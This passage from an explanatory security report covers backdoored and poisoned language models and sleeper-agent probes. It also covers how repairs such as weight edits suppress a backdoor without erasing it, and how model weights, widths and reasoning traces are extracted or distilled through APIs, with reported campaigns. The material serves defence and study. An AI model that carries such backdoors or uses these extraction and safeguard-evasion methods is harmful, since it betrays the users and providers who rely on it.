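averaged over the prompts. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, since a poisoned model tends to process a trigger almost separately. *E* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a particular reply. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest *L* and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

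Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned one fixed reply (88%), and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. They counted an insecure-code model as detected if the scanner found a string that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The scanner didn't flag any of 13 clean models.

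Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even if the rate were 2%, a company screening 1,000 downloaded models would get about 20 false alarms, possibly more than there are real backdoors among them.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because inexact versions often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model family, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could elicit the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language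 models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence, and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply.

This method also depends on the model memorising its poisoned examples, and memorisation may be weaker when the trigger is a meaning rather than a string. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model whose backdoor fires when a user is obsessive about the Harry Potter books. When they looked for leaked training examples, only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger. If someone creates a backdoor by editing neurons directly, as in Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), there may be no poisoned examples to leak.

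Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different test. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal representations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and rank these by how much the models differ. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones for the Harry Potter backdoor, and 7 above for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once. Prompts on related subjects also rose in the ranking, which gives an investigator a lead. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor.

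Many downloads are LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that customise a model without changing its original weights. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes a way to screen them by computing statistics on their weights, without running the model. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures how far an adapter shifts the internal direction associated with refusing requests, compared with the trusted base model. All five backdoored adapters shifted it more than the one clean adapter did, but a single clean adapter is too few to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag clean adapters.

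Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity as it runs, using a simple classifier called a linear probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes have achieved an AUROC above 99% in detecting when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, meaning that they scored a random triggered case higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Researchers had built these models for the purpose, and the same signal may not appear in another model family or after an attacker has trained the model to evade the probe.

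Detecting a trigger doesn't provide a way to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity along a probe's direction, but this worked no better than pushing it in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also found that, in models with a language-switching backdoor, features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the response.

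### Tracing a bad output to its training data

Sometimes a team learns of the poisoning only after an attack has worked, and wants to trace one bad output to the training examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji, Zheng and Zhao did this for image and malware classifiers in *Poison Forensics* (2022). They grouped the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then used a quick approximate method to make the model forget one group at a time. If the model still made the mistake just as confidently, they ruled the group out. They repeated this on smaller and smaller groups until only suspected poison remained. Across six kinds of attack, more than 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poison, and they found more than 96.8% of the poison.

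Language models have far more training data, and the usual tool is an estimate called an influence function. For a training example *z* and an output *q*, it is roughly

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, which determines how training on *z* changes each weight. ∇*L*(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the output *q*. *H* describes how sensitive the loss is to each pair of weights. A large positive result means training on *z* made the output more likely.

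A model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 8 billion numbers for every document, which is 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing the gradients of 100 million documents would take 1.6 million terabytes, so researchers compress them heavily. They also approximate *H*. Computing the gradients still requires running the whole corpus through the model again, which takes about as much computation as a training pass. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but searched only part of the training data. In 2024, Chang and colleagues at Google searched a full corpus of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. They also found that keyword search was better than their method at finding documents that stated a given fact.

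Text search also takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2025, can search trillions of training tokens in seconds for passages that match an output word for word. Text search is probably the best place to start when looking for a planted command or a rare trigger string. It won't find paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the output. All these methods need the training corpus, so a customer of a closed model has to ask the provider to run them.

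### Withdrawing, rolling back and retraining

| Repair | What the team needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | A fallback, such as an older model or human reviewers | Some or all of the service |
| Roll back | A checkpoint from before the poison, and records that prove it | Whatever the model has learned since |
| Retrain without the bad data | The full training set, and a way to tell which records to leave out | Time and computing power |
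| Fine-tune on clean data | A few hundred trusted examples | Very little, but the backdoor often survives |
| Edit the weights | The weights and, for some methods, a trusted base model or knowledge of the trigger | Some ability or safety training, if the edit cuts too much |
| Unlearn the bad data | The poisoned examples, already identified | Any assurance that their effects are gone |

Withdrawing the model contains the damage while the team chooses a repair. Rolling back works well if the poison arrived late in training, for example in a fine-tuning set from one contractor, because the team can return to the checkpoint saved just before that set was used. When pre-training data is poisoned, there is rarely a clean checkpoint worth returning to. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way in, and a model saved before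 then is almost untrained.

Retraining without the poisoned data is the only repair guaranteed to remove its influence, provided the team finds all of it. If the team removes 90% of a few thousand poisoned documents, the few hundred left may still be enough to create some backdoors. It is safer to drop everything from the suspect source, including records that look harmless.

Bourtoule and colleagues showed in 2021 how to reduce the computation needed for retraining. They split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers, so that removing a record means retraining only one model. If poisoned records were spread across every part, all the models would need retraining. A company that gives each supplier's data its own part would have to retrain only one model if that supplier reported a problem.

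### Repairing the model without retraining it

Fine-tuning on clean data, which teams may try first because it takes little compute, can leave a backdoor in place. In Syros and colleagues' coding agents, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning on clean tasks. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) compared several repairs on Llama 2 chat models that had been backdoored with five different attacks to refuse harmless requests when a trigger appeared. The table shows the average attack success rate, which is the share of prompts with the trigger that got the malicious response.

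| Repair | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning (removing low-value weights) | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| CROW, an earlier removal method | 51.4% | 68.4% |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% |

Clean fine-tuning had no effect here. It worked better when the backdoor was in a LoRA adapter and the team retrained only the adapter, which cut the smaller model's average to 52.3%.

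Li and Kim's own method is one of the three in SecurityLab's report. The defender makes six copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each, then trains six more copies on only the clean data. By comparing each backdoored copy with a clean one, the defender sees which internal channels change whenever a model learns a backdoor, whatever its trigger. The defender resets those channels in the suspect model (3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% in the larger one) and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean model for comparison. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues similarly plant known backdoors so that the unknown one clusters with them.

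The results are impressive, but the larger model still responds to its trigger a quarter of the time, so it isn't safe to put back into service. Li and Kim's tests used known attacks and models from 2023, and a newer attack may not leave the same signature.

SecurityLab's report describes a second method from Li and Kim, published in an October paper. It edits a LoRA adapter directly, finding the directions that carry the backdoor's influence and removing them from the weights. This lowered the attack success rate from almost 100% to under 10% without retraining. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images. In one test, it cut attack success from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with a 2.73% rate of the target output in clean models.

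These edits can remove too much. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the direction behind refusing harmful requests, so simply deleting the backdoor's direction made models less safe. The NEEDLE method protects the overlap, but it requires the defender to know something about the trigger.

In November, Fu and Gao (2026) asked in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* whether such edits really remove the backdoor. Their own version of the edit took under five seconds and cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to zero on 1,000 test samples. They didn't need the trigger to find the direction, because adding a polite phrase such as "thank you" to ordinary prompts revealed nearly the same one. They then retrained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack worked on 91.7% to 100% of prompts for most of the published methods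 they tried, including Li and Kim's October method, NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch.

When a clean model was trained on the same five examples, the attack success rate was still 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two, so the repaired models were only one pass closer to a working backdoor. The backdoor may stay dormant if nobody trains the repaired model on poisoned data again, but a company that keeps updating its model from the source that poisoned it has more reason to worry. Fu and Gao also built a stronger edit, after which the attack worked on an average of 1.3% of prompts after one pass and 43.3% after two, in a test on 50 prompts with three random seeds. They don't name the vaccine-style method among those they retrained, so it's unclear whether a model repaired that way would relapse as quickly.

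Machine unlearning tries to adjust a model's weights as if it had never seen a known set of bad examples. Researchers developed it partly for people who want their personal data removed, and it also seemed useful for cleaning up after poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models, against attacks that made the model worse in general and attacks on particular inputs. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. They concluded that unlearning offered little benefit over retraining.

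Later work has mostly supported them. Fu and Gao cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning brought back behaviour that a model had supposedly unlearned. One, from May 2026, attributes this to minor components of the model's representations that still hold the link to that behaviour after the main ones are suppressed. Results are more hopeful for targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal activity is disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in the models tested, it improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. For a model that handles money or runs commands, retraining or a rollback is still the repair to aim for.

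### The CoSAI playbook, applied to a fraud classifier

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for training data poisoning, in a format that security software can run. A program first scans the training set for odd labels or shifts in the data's distribution and assigns anomaly scores. A person then reviews the scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns, and judges how likely poisoning is. In the example, a record counts as anomalous if it scores above 0.85, but a team can't interpret that threshold until it has tried its own detector on clean data. The playbook has no steps for what to do if the reviewer finds poisoning. The framework covers containment, removal and recovery elsewhere, and a team has to add those steps to the playbook itself.

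In a hypothetical case, a payments company trains version 7 of its fraud classifier on 1 March, using 12 million past transactions labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. On 1 June, a data supplier reports that an intruder altered labels in the files it delivered between 10 January and 20 February. Those files hold 300,000 of the 12 million records.

The team first looks up which models used the files and finds that version 7 did but version 6, trained on 1 December, did not. It then copies the weights, data and logs, because CoSAI advises taking forensic copies before containment, and takes version 7 offline. In CoSAI's example table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for that decision, the engineers carry it out, and legal staff advise.

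The team puts version 6 back into service, and staff review large payments by hand because the model wasn't trained on the fraud patterns of the past six months. The team can't be sure that version 6 is clean. The supplier's dates may be wrong, and an intruder who already had access in November could have tampered with version 6 too. The team asks the supplier for hashes of its older files and compares them with hashes of the files it received.

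Next the team runs the playbook's scan on the 300,000 records. Fraud labels, unlike most, can often be checked later against chargebacks, which are payments a bank reversed after a dispute. A record labeled "legitimate" that later had a chargeback is suspicious, and a cluster of them involving one type of merchant suggests what the intruder wanted. Whatever the scan finds, the team drops all 300,000 records, only 2.5% of the data, and trains version 8 from scratch. Retraining a classifier of this size may take only hours, so there is little reason to risk fine-tuning or unlearning instead.

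To test the result, the team replays three months of logged transactions through versions 7 and 8. Payments that version 7 approved and version 8 flags may be frauds that got through. Any two training runs disagree on some cases, so the team also trains a second copy of version 8 with a different random seed and measures how often the two copies disagree. Suppose the copies disagree on 6,000 transactions, and versions 7 and 8 disagree on 7,500. If many of the extra 1,500 share a feature that is rare among the 6,000, that feature is probably the trigger, and the team can search for it in older payments. The team then returns version 8 to service in stages and monitors it more closely than usual.

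Nearly every step depends on something the company saved before 1 June:

| Record | What it lets the team do |
|---|---|
| The supplier's files as delivered, with hashes and arrival dates | Separate the tampered deliveries and compare them with the supplier's clean copies |
| A list of the files behind each model version | Find every affected model |
| Version 6, with its own list of files | Roll back |
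| The training code, settings and random seeds | Train version 8 and its twin |
| The inputs, score and model version for each transaction | Replay past decisions and look for victims |
| Chargebacks, linked to the original transactions | Check labels without relying on the supplier |

How long the company keeps its records also matters. If it deletes transaction inputs after 30 days, it can still train a clean model, but it can't replay the payments that version 7 approved in March and April.

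## How can a model be copied by sending it questions?

How close a copy has to be to the original model depends on what the copier wants it for. Some copiers want the exact parameters. Others want fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes, even if its parameters differ. A business rival may want only the model's skill at a task and won't mind if the copy makes different mistakes.

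Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent payments. A fraudster who wants to test payments on a copy needs one with high fidelity, meaning it makes the same mistakes as the original, because those mistakes let fraudulent payments through. Another bank that copies the model to avoid building its own only wants to catch fraud, so it would accept a copy that makes fewer mistakes.

Attackers can recover the exact parameters of some small models. With large language models, researchers have recovered only the final layer. Someone who wants a working copy therefore has to train another model on the original's answers, which mainly transfers skill.

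### Solving for a small model's parameters

Logistic regression is a simple kind of model that companies use for yes-or-no predictions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and converts the total *t* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

Anyone who sees the probability can undo that last step, because

*t* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The attacker chose the inputs, so the only unknowns in *t* are the weights and the bias, and each query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), *d* + 1 suitable queries are therefore enough. For a model with two inputs, that means three queries:

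| Inputs | Probability returned | *t* | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | The bias is 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | The second weight is −1 |

The attacker can now work out the model's answer to any other query without sending it. For the inputs (3, 1), the total is 3 − 1 = 2, and the probability is 0.881. However, the queries (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) would reveal nothing about the second weight, because the second input is always 0. Rounding also makes the estimates less accurate. If the service returned 0.73 instead of 0.731, the attacker would estimate the first weight as 0.995 instead of 1.

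Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied one logistic regression on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

BigML's models were decision trees, which sort each input through a series of questions and have no equation to solve. But each answer came with a confidence value that depended on the input's path through the tree, so the value could be used to identify that path. The researchers could find where the tree branched by changing the inputs and watching for a new value. Copying the larger tree took 4,013 queries, which would have cost between $0.40 and $20 at BigML's prices.

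An obvious defense is to return only the model's answer, without a probability. Tramèr and colleagues found that this slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Attacks that used only the answers needed up to 100 times as many queries, yet copies of several types of model still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Recovering one layer of a language model

A large language model passes its input through many layers, with nonlinear steps in between, so its answers don't give simple equations for most of its weights. The last layer is an exception. It takes a list of *h* numbers, *g*, from the layer before it and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

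*z* = *W* *g*.

*W* is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Researchers call *h* the model's width. A later step turns the scores *z* into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

In early 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to measure the width of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For example, a tiny model with five tokens and a width of 2 gives each answer as a list of five scores, and it builds every list by mixing the same two columns of *W*. Once an attacker has two different lists, any third list is a mixture of those two. The number of lists that aren't mixtures of the others, called the rank, is therefore 2, the same as the width.

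The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real model, the open model Pythia 1.4B. Its width is 2,048, so each of about the first 2,048 answers added something new and later ones didn't. Small rounding errors in the scores prevent an exact reading of the rank, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the size of each new contribution.

The same answers also reveal *W*, except for one ambiguity. Mixing the columns of *W* in any reversible way and adjusting the earlier layers to undo the mixing would leave the model's answers unchanged, because *W* *g* = (*W* *G*)(*G*⁻¹ *g*) for any invertible square table *G*. An attacker can therefore recover *W* *G* but can't tell which *G* it contains. Mathematicians call this recovering *W* "up to a linear transformation".

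Commercial APIs did not show customers the full list of scores. They returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised a few tokens at a time until these appeared in the results, then corrected for the amount they had added. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. The table gives the costs for four of them:

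| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers didn't extract the final layers of the two gpt-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attack afterwards.

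OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other changes, not letting customers adjust scores and view probabilities in the same request, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

The attack reveals only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer would hold 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. The width can help a competitor estimate the model's overall size, which developers often keep secret.

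### Training a copy on the answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on another model's answers to prompts. The other model is called the teacher, and the developer doesn't need to know its weights. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that many developers do this lawfully, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, and that OpenAI sells tools for it.

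A developer who owns the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, which shows how close the other tokens came to being chosen. Outsiders usually see only the chosen tokens, so they need more answers to learn the same thing.

An outsider starts by choosing prompts, which determine what the copy will learn, so someone who wants a good coding model sends coding tasks. The model being copied can help write the prompts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia and had ChatGPT produce about 6,000 more in the same style. For a broader copy, they used conversations that people had already posted online, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT.

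The outsider then collects the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The answers can be inexpensive. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $4,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, says that the student's ability depends partly on how many answers the outsider can get and how much computing power is available to train it.

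The teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to the same task, and training makes the better ones more likely. A program can check answers in mathematics, but not legal advice or a market analysis, so a strong model can score these against a marking guide instead. The student then learns the teacher's judgement from scores on its own answers, without the teacher's answers appearing in the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports such grading requests in one campaign against its Claude models. It also says that attackers may use a model to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A monitor that looks only for people collecting long answers could miss both kinds of request.

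In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on the same mathematics questions in different ways. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, and reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case.

Distillation can help reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to build on. If a student model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. If distillation raises the chance per try to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises to 81%. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their own models, where distillation improved first-try accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, but did more to increase the share of problems a model could solve in many tries.

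### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

A model's final answer to a hard geometry problem may be just "17". A student model trained on that reply learns the answer to this problem, which is little help with the next one. The reasoning trace might run to 2,000 tokens, including a false start, the check that exposed it, and the method that worked. The student learns to predict each of those tokens, and many of the steps are useful in other problems.

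Providers therefore tend to hide the trace and show a summary. OpenAI tested how much difference this makes and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), the teacher was a model in the same class as OpenAI's flagship Astra and worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the summaries customers see and another on the full traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws.

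| Test | Reasoning allowed | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | About 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

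The student trained on full traces did better than the one trained on summaries on both tests when it had a large token budget. With a small budget it did worse on ExploitBench, possibly because it had learned to work at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much ability an attacker can transfer. These results come from a single student model, and OpenAI says it is still testing others. They also show only what full traces add to summaries, and the student trained on summaries may have learned a good deal too.

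Javaheri and colleagues had reached a more worrying conclusion two months earlier. They chose a teacher model whose full reasoning traces they could see and had another model summarise those traces. They then gave the summaries and final answers to a weak 3-billion-parameter model, which filled in the missing steps. The reconstructed reasoning only had to be useful for training, even if it differed from the original. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions did about as well as students trained on the real traces. The researchers report similar success against commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

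The two results are compatible because the methods and tasks differed. OpenAI trained its student on the summaries as they were, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded them first. A weak model can probably fill in the steps of a mathematics problem once it has the answer and some hints, but reconstructing hundreds of thousands of tokens of searching through unfamiliar software would be much harder.

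More reinforcement learning might also have closed the gap in OpenAI's test. The small amount used reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, though the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8 on ExploitBench. Hiding the traces probably slows down an attacker who wants to copy long, complex skills, but a summary still reveals a lot.

### How much of the original a copy gets

In 2023, several groups said their cheap imitations of ChatGPT were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies trained to imitate ChatGPT across many tasks were no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

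The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it gave another list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often didn't notice when a confident, well-organised answer was wrong.

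Narrow copying worked much better. This table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Training on the narrow data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has.

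Results from 2025 seem to show that a student model can improve greatly by training on another model's reasoning. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released student models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning from its own R1 model. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student of the same size on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and it went from solving 8 of 30 contest problems to 15.

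These students clearly gained more than a style. But they started from much stronger base models than those available in 2023, and they learned from full reasoning traces. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much new mathematics, so they probably taught the students to use what they already knew more patiently, by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This fits the earlier conclusion about pre-training. Distillation is therefore a greater threat to providers now than it was in 2023, because a rival can start from a capable open model and copy only what that model lacks. Copying facts that the base model never learned still takes many questions, since the attacker has to ask about them one by one.

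Some of a model's improvement after distillation may not come from the teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, July 2026), a study published by the AI company CTGT, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of an open OpenAI model. The student improved, but another copy of the OpenAI model, trained on its own outputs, reached the same score. So if a rival's model improves after a burst of suspicious queries, a provider can't assume that the queries explain the whole gain.

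### Whether safeguards and hidden traits carry over

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum also warns of copies that have the original's abilities without its protections. But Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic when trained on more of its conversations, because the imitations learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests.

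The difference probably lies in the training data. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT include some refusals, and a student model trained on them learns to refuse too. Someone who collects 100,000 solved coding problems gets almost no refusals and can delete the few that turn up. Some safeguards are also outside the model, such as programs that screen prompts and staff who close abusive accounts, and questioning the model cannot copy them. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for attackers who target a particular skill, but it is a prediction about the attackers' models, not a measurement of them.

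Unwanted traits don't always carry over to the copy. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched harmless questions. Yu and colleagues found that student models trained on its financial reasoning were no more censored than the original American model. Backdoors usually shouldn't carry over either, and Haselhorst and colleagues' detection test relies on this.

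That isn't a safe rule, however. The security vendor Penligent notes that in other experiments, students have picked up hidden traits from a teacher's numbers, code and reasoning traces. In the best-known one, from 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it generate number sequences. A student trained on those sequences named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed. An outsider copying a closed model nearly always uses a different base, so this is a bigger concern for companies that distil their own models.

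### Stolen weight files and recovered training data

Someone who breaks into a provider's servers and copies the weight file gets the entire model at once, including knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. The stolen model will still refuse the requests its developer trained it to refuse, although the thief can try to remove this behavior by fine-tuning.

Model extraction doesn't require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a group that obtained hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models by manipulating its own exchanges with them. The group did not break OpenAI's encryption, get into a database or reach stored conversations.

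Attackers can also query a model to learn about its training data. For example, they may try to find out whether a certain patient's record was included, or get the model to repeat private text it memorised. They use the same API as someone copying the model, but they may not care how well it works, and most of the harm falls on the people whose information is in the data.

Copying a model can also expose its training data. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, store training examples among their parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that extracting such a model reveals a great deal about those examples. If a hospital had trained one on patient records, an attacker who copied the model would also have information about individual patients.

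## What have the large distillation campaigns done, and what is disputed about them?

Adversarial distillation is distillation done without the provider's permission, usually by evading its access rules. Almost everything the public knows about large campaigns comes from the US government and the American companies that say they were victims. Most accusations are against Chinese developers, who compete with those companies.

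Suspicion of distillation became widespread in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

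### Three disclosures in February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically, and had hidden the source of their requests by using other companies' routing services. Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and said that such attacks had increased over the previous year.

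Anthropic gave the most detailed account, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after | What linked the traffic to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
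| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Some of its prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces to train on. Others asked for inoffensive versions of political questions, which Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted so that it could train its own models to steer users away from censored subjects.

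Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch alone proves little, since ordinary customers also move to new models quickly, but it shows how fast an organised group can start collecting outputs from a new model.

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as its network address, time and account details. If it identified individual researchers, it's strong evidence, much better than a network address alone, which anyone can disguise with a proxy. However, Anthropic described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the finding. It has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in the same post that the attacks strengthen the case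 for those restrictions.

### Alibaba and the grey market

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. According to Anthropic's letter, the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

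Uren focuses more on the market that makes such campaigns possible. Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and a supply chain exists to give them access. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers, fake identity documents or a way to pay in local currency. Proxy services called transfer stations then pass on the queries and hide their origin. Customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some transfer stations sell records of customers' conversations to Chinese developers as training data.

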